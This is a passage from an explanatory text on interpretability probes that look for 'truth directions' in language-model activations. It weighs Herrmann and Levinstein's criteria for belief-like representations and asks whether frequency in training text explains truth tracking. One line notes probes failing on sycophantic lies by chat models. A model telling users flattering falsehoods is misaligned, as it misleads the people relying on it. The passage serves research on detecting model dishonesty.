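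But frequency does not explain all of the results. Translation hardly changed perplexity but reduced AUROC considerably. Topics with low perplexity, which the training text presumably covers better, were not more robust. For example, separation fell sharply for American history but not for electrical engineering. Negation barely affected perplexity or the non-linear probe's performance, which supports the earlier conclusion that probes fail on negated statements largely because of how researchers train them.

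### Conditions for a belief-like representation

Whether a direction "represents truth" depends partly on what counts as representing it. Herrmann and Levinstein, the two philosophers who had earlier tested probes on negated statements, propose four conditions in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that a belief-like internal representation should meet: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They treat each condition as a matter of degree.

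Accuracy means that the representation gives mostly right answers to questions the model ought to be able to answer. Truth directions do well on short factual statements but less well when the model has to count or calculate. However, accuracy alone is weak evidence that a direction tracks truth, because people can only label claims that are already settled. For these claims, "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online" and with "accepted by scientists", so a probe could be detecting any of these properties.

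Coherence requires that judgements be logically consistent and stay the same when a statement is reworded. A representation that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should also work on sentences joined with "and" or "or". The general direction t_G handles negation well in the middle and later layers of capable models, and probes usually transfer to compound sentences. Rewording is a bigger problem, because even new probes do worse on translated statements, and irrelevant text before a statement can change how a probe classifies it. The condition is only partly met, and meeting it would not rule out a false system, because the rule h is as logically consistent as g.

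Herrmann and Levinstein use "uniformity" to mean that the same method of reading the representation works in every domain. They count a direction whose sign flips between subjects as two methods. LLaMA-2-13B fails this standard on number comparisons, while the 70-billion-parameter model passes. The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary is strong evidence for uniformity, but the failures on sycophantic lies are evidence against it, at least in chat models.

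The last condition, use, is the hardest to test. The model should use the representation as a person uses a belief, combining it with other information to produce its output. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model advises someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, the shift has affected its reasoning as a change of belief would.

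The evidence for use is much narrower. Marks and Tegmark used a truth direction to change whether a model labels a statement TRUE or FALSE, but a direction learned from merely probable text sometimes did this nearly as well. In an experiment closer to the umbrella example, shifting premises towards "false" changed a probe's reading of the next statement. However, that experiment measured another activation, not a decision. Truth directions can clearly affect outputs, but it remains uncertain whether models use them as beliefs.

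Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must also be stable over time, although they suggest that some beliefs should survive new information within a conversation. If beliefs must be stable, the inversions in Gemma 3 would be evidence against the direction representing belief.

Accuracy is the only one of the four conditions that connects the representation to the world. In a model trained on the two-rule texts with 20% of them correct, a direction that marks h as true could be coherent, uniform and used, and only someone with other information about the capitals could see that it is wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since whoever controls the training text could mislead a model about almost anything. They choose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would better explain why models perform well.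 For models trained on artificial data, they accept that reasonableness may be the better standard. By that standard, the direction for h would represent a reasonable but false belief, so it would be belief-like without tracking truth.

### Tracking truth because most text is right

A direction that comes from co-occurrence can still be a good guide to truth. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a system's goal does not determine how it achieves that goal. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many situations because doing so helps them reproduce. Similarly, a model that only has to predict text may predict it better by tracking what is true, if people mostly write true things.

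This reply is stronger than it may seem, because it does not even require most text to be right. Suppose that a share c of the statements about a subject are correct and that the rest are spread evenly over m different errors. The correct answer is then the most common one whenever

c > (1 − c)/m, which is the same as c > 1/(m + 1)

If nine different errors are equally common, correct statements need to make up only a little over 10% of the total to outnumber each of them. People who are right about the capital of France all name the same city, while people who guess at random contradict one another. Agreement between independent sources is therefore evidence of truth, and a model that picks up on it is doing more than repeating what most writers said. This is compatible with Krestnikov's experiment, in which correct answers kept an advantage over four random errors.

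The reply fails when errors agree, as in popular misconceptions, because correct statements must then outnumber the errors. It also matters whether the statements are independent. If a thousand websites copy one false claim, it appears a thousand times in the training text but has only one source. Krestnikov makes the related point that coordinated misinformation could pass through filters that rely on errors being diverse.

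The direction also offers little help with facts that appear rarely in the training data. A few mentions don't establish a clear majority view, and the model may not have memorised any answer. The activations can still fall on one side of a probe's boundary, but their position is then little evidence of whether the statement is true. A probe can also fail on well-known facts if the statement is badly misspelled, or if the conversation has led the model to answer as someone who denies them.

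The reply is weakest for disputed or unsettled questions, where a truth detector would be most useful. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples are whether string theory is correct and whether most people benefit from multivitamins. Researchers can confirm that a direction tracks truth only on questions they can already answer, and text is reliable on most of those. If most writers are wrong about an open question, a direction that follows frequency will be wrong too, and researchers can't detect this from its high accuracy on capital cities.
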